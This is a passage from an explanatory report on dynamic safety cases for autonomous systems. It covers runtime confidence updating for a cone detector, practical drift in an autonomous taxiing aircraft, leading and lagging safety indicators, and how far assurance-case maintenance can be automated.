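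Waymo kept operating on city streets, where the claim about closed freeway lanes does not matter. But a second recall on the same day reopens a claim about city driving too, because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Updating confidence during operation

Herd and Heinemann use indicators to raise and lower confidence in a claim while a system runs. Their method starts with an opinion formed before release, divided into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and then adds results from operation.

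For their traffic-cone detector, the indicator covers ten camera frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The ten results form a second opinion, which updates the first:

new opinion = ¬indicator ⊠ (old opinion ⊕ indicator)

The sign ⊕ adds the evidence behind the two opinions, as if the ten frames were ten more tests. The sign ⊠ applies a penalty by moving some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. Suppose belief starts at 0.80 and uncertainty at 0.20, and the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator:

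| Violations in ten frames | Belief after adding the evidence | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Each violation counts twice, once as a failed test and once in the penalty, so the result is no longer an ordinary probability. Herd and Heinemann do this deliberately so that violations have an immediate effect. If belief starts from the detector's large test, three violations would lower it from 0.956 to 0.955 without the penalty, but to about 0.72 with it. Belief would then need about 11,500 clean frames to return to 0.95. Herd and Heinemann also add uncertainty to the original opinion, which shortens the recovery by giving the old evidence less weight.

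The rule doesn't always work as intended. If belief and uncertainty both start at 0.50, a set of ten frames with one violation raises belief to 0.72, because the nine clean frames outweigh the penalty.

A changed opinion about one claim also changes confidence in the claims above it, through the same rules that combined the claims before release. If a parent claim needs both good data and a good model, lower confidence in the model lowers confidence in the parent. Herd and Heinemann describe this step but report results only for the claim about the detector's performance.

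In a driving-simulator test of the method, belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then recovered slowly. During a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short drive at night left some uncertainty because it supplied too few frames. The monitor could count the misses exactly because the simulator provides the position of every cone, information that a car on a real road doesn't have.

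A simple pass/fail trigger would react to the same violations and is easier to audit. But it would not count long periods without trouble in the car's favor, or show how little is known about driving at night. The graded method does both, but someone still has to choose the level of disbelief at which the car must slow down or stop, which brings back a pass/fail rule. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a minimum period, to keep the system from switching back and forth. They did not test the two approaches against each other. For severe hazards, a team would probably do best to keep the simple trigger and use the graded opinion to decide where to collect more data.

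### Moving towards the limit

A system can meet every criterion while its risk rises. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how this happens through "practical drift". Operators relax a safeguard slightly to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another.

Their illustration is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the centre line of the runway. One safeguard disconnects the network when it gets the aircraft's position wrong. To free the runway sooner, the operators let the error grow larger before this safeguard acts. Later they also delay the emergency braking. The numbers are invented:

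| | Approved system | First change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |
| Compared with the approved risk | 1 | 1.49 | 15 |
| Meets the safety target? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first change raises the risk by half but leaves it in the same official category, so a rule based on categories would allow the change. The second change violates the target, possibly before any aircraft has left a runway. A more detailed indicator would have given an earlier warning, because the disconnecting safeguard was allowed to fail at most twice in ten taxi operations and failed four times after the first change.

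How close a result is to the limit should affect the next decision. Suppose the clinic tests the same number of dictated messages every quarter, and the upper bound on the share of urgent ones missed goes from 2.9% to 3.5%, 4.0% and 4.6%. Every result meets the 5% limit, but the bound has risen by almost 0.6 points a quarter and only 0.4 points remain, so on this trend the system will exceed the limit in about two months. The clinic should renew the authorisation for less than two months, look for the cause, and refuse any new version that gives up accuracy for speed. A short renewal does little harm if the trend is due to chance, which is possible with only four results.

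### Late warnings, proxies and frequent updates

The first difficulty with monitoring is that rare harms appear too late. If a system kills someone once in ten million hours, death counts will not reveal the danger during a pilot. UL 4600 therefore does not accept lagging indicators, such as death counts, on their own. Waymo's lane entries were an early warning, since the company reported no collisions or injuries from them, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

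Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that nobody can guarantee in advance that leading indicators will predict the harm. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of these reports any loss that no lower-level indicator had predicted. Because the report comes after the loss, it can only help prevent a repeat, so severe hazards still need an independent safeguard.

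Monitors also measure proxies. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never breach Herd and Heinemann's limit, and confidence in its performance would rise. Frames without cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road increases confidence. The team could fix both faults by lowering the limit and ignoring frames without cones. To find less obvious faults, Ratiu and colleagues look for cases in which a high-level claim fails while the indicators below it show no problem. UL 4600 also recommends comparing predictions based on the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, but neither check works for harm that nobody reports.

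The third objection is that updates arrive faster than people can review them. If each update reopens three claims, each claim takes two hours to review and the team has 30 hours a week, it can review five updates a week. A coding agent could produce that many in a morning. Recording dependencies reduces the number of claims to reopen, but if that isn't enough, the team has to release less often. Ratiu and colleagues propose treating it as a sign of overload when an indicator shows a new violation before anyone has finished analysing the last one. They recommend immediate emergency measures in that situation. For high risks, responses to violations can range from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet.

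### What to automate

A dynamic safety case is connected to monitors that keep checking its claims during operation. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) contrasts this with a traditional case, which people have to reassess and update by hand and which may become obsolete before they do.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep an assurance case valid after release. A monitor reopens a claim when an assumption fails or confidence drops below a limit such as 0.95. After a change, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Tools then repeat the proofs that take little effort, and people handle the claims with the highest stakes. So far the researchers have built only the part used before release. For a robot that inspects nuclear stores, their software rewrites the argument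 whenever the results of one of its two verification tools change, but people still link the other's results by hand.

Computers are good at following recorded dependencies. Goswami's program took a median of less than 20 milliseconds to select the cheapest sufficient evidence from collections of 500 items, although some collections with more complex dependencies took over a minute. The records must also show which pieces of evidence work only in combination. When Goswami replaced each "and" connecting such pieces with separate links, the program wrongly reported that the evidence was sufficient in 135 of 267 tasks.

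Software cannot select evidence for a property that nobody listed. A person gave Goswami's program the list of properties, and Goswami leaves finding them automatically as an open problem. People may also need to judge which parts of a case a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an existing method in which people must inspect the meaning of the case and the system to remove false alarms.

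Nirujan and colleagues found in their review that automated gates can already block an update that misses a safety threshold. But the systems they studied rarely sent warnings raised during operation to a person who had to respond. A warning that reopens a claim should therefore go to the claim's owner, with a deadline for responding and a default action, such as withdrawing the feature, if the owner misses it.

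*ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, allows the software that evaluates the case to report whether the case is still valid, but forbids it from taking control of the system. The healthcare platform's monitor, which kept starting unneeded repairs, shows the danger of ignoring this restriction. An emergency stop can still act automatically, but it should be a separate safeguard with its own claim and tests.
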